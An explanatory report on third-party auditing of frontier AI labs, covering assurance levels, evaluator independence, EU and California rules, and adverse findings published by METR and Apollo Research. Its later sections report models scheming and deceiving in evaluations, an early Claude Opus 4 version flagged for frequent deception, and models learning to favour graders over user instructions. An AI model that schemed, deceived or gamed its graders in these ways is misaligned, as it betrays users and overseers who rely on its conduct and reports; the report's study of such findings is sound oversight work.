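*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, defines four AI Assurance Levels according to how much confidence an audit can justify. The lowest covers time-limited audits of a particular system with limited access. The highest requires continuous verification that would catch a company actively trying to deceive its auditors. The paper recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the next one up as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

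These levels would make it harder for a company to present a short pilot as a full audit. Transluce's six weeks with a handful of models would probably rank near the bottom, which is no criticism of Transluce. The levels help less with conflicts of interest, because an auditor could have deep access and still want the client's next contract. A buyer or regulator would need to know both how much the auditor saw and what business it stood to lose.

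European rules come closest to requiring independence. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have independent outside evaluators test their riskiest models. The code defines independent evaluators as those who have no financial, operational or management dependency on the developer and who reach their conclusions free from its control. But the developer picks the evaluator. It can also skip the outside test if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

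The definition is open to dispute. A seller that earns 60% of its revenue from one developer clearly depends on it, but this is much less clear for a seller that earns 5%, or one that earns nothing but hopes the developer will buy it. Regulators could set a revenue threshold and treat acquisition talks as a form of dependence, as they do with some conflicts in financial auditing.

California's SB 53 mostly requires transparency. Large developers have to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a model, disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require them to hire an evaluator, and it doesn't define what makes one independent. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026)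 reports that California and dozens of countries now want mandatory audits, but that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

An audit requirement could make matters worse if developers paid their own auditors, because every developer would need a certificate and lenient auditors would attract more customers. A law would do more good if it also barred developers from choosing their auditors and gave a regulator the full report. It would also have to specify what happens after a bad result. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

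### Whether assessors have published bad news about clients

Assessors without a commercial stake have published adverse findings about AI companies. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic couldn't block publication of this finding, which concerned a central safety claim.

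Apollo Research has the best record among organisations that sell products, though its strongest examples date from before it became a company. In December 2024 it reported that several frontier models, including OpenAI's o1, could scheme when strongly nudged to pursue a goal. OpenAI had given Apollo early access to o1. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, included Apollo's advice against deploying an early version of the model because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic trained the model further before releasing it.

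Apollo has continued to report problems in joint work with OpenAI. In one project, it reported that as reinforcement learning progressed, models could increasingly favour what graders preferred over users' instructions, or over what OpenAI's leaders had said they wanted. This reflects badly on a client's training methods, but it is weaker evidence of independence than METR's review because OpenAI took part in the research and evidently didn't mind its publication. The finding also doesn't hurt sales of Watcher, since evidence that models misbehave is a good reason to buy a monitor.

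Goodfire has not yet produced a comparable example about OpenAI, but their agreement was less than three weeks old in early December 2026. Goodfire's work with Ai2 exposed unwanted behaviour in Ai2's models, but Ai2 had little to lose by publishing it. OpenAI has much more to lose, and it will be the main reader of Goodfire's findings.

Nearly all these examples were easier to publish because the fault was in an early version or the developer could describe it as a research problem it was already working on. No assessor that is paid or sells products appears to have published, over a client's objection, a finding that threatened the release of a finished model. During its pilot, Apollo could have to decide whether to publish such a finding. It is examining whether OpenAI's training rewarded models for subverting their developers. If it did, the affected model may be one that OpenAI is about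 to sell.
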